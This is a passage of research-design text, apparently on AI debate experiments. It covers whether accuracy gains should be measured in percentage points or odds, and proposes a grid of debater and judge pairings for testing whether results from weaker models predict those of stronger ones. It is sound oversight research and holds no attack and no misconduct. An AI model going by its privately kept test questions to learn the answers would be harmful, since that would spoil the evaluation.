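This only works if the steps are equal, and whether they are depends on the scale. Going from 60% to 70% and from 85% to 95% are both gains of 10 points, but the first multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 1.6 and the second by about 3.4. A claim that only the gap matters would be more convincing if it held in both percentage points and odds, and for spotting wrong answers as well as solving problems.

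Repeating the grid with a critic free to agree would separate the effect of the rules from that of the models. Training all 16 pairings would be too expensive, but researchers could train just the weakest and strongest debaters against the weakest and strongest judges. Running each of those four pairings three times would take 12 runs.

Researchers could also use the grid to test whether results from weaker models carry over to stronger ones. They would first run the nine pairings that include neither the strongest debater nor the strongest judge, then use those results to publish predictions for the other seven before running them. Accurate predictions would give some reason to trust the next extrapolation, at least over a similar increase in strength. Researchers could then add each new generation of models to the grid, keeping the questions private so that no model could learn the answers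 in training.
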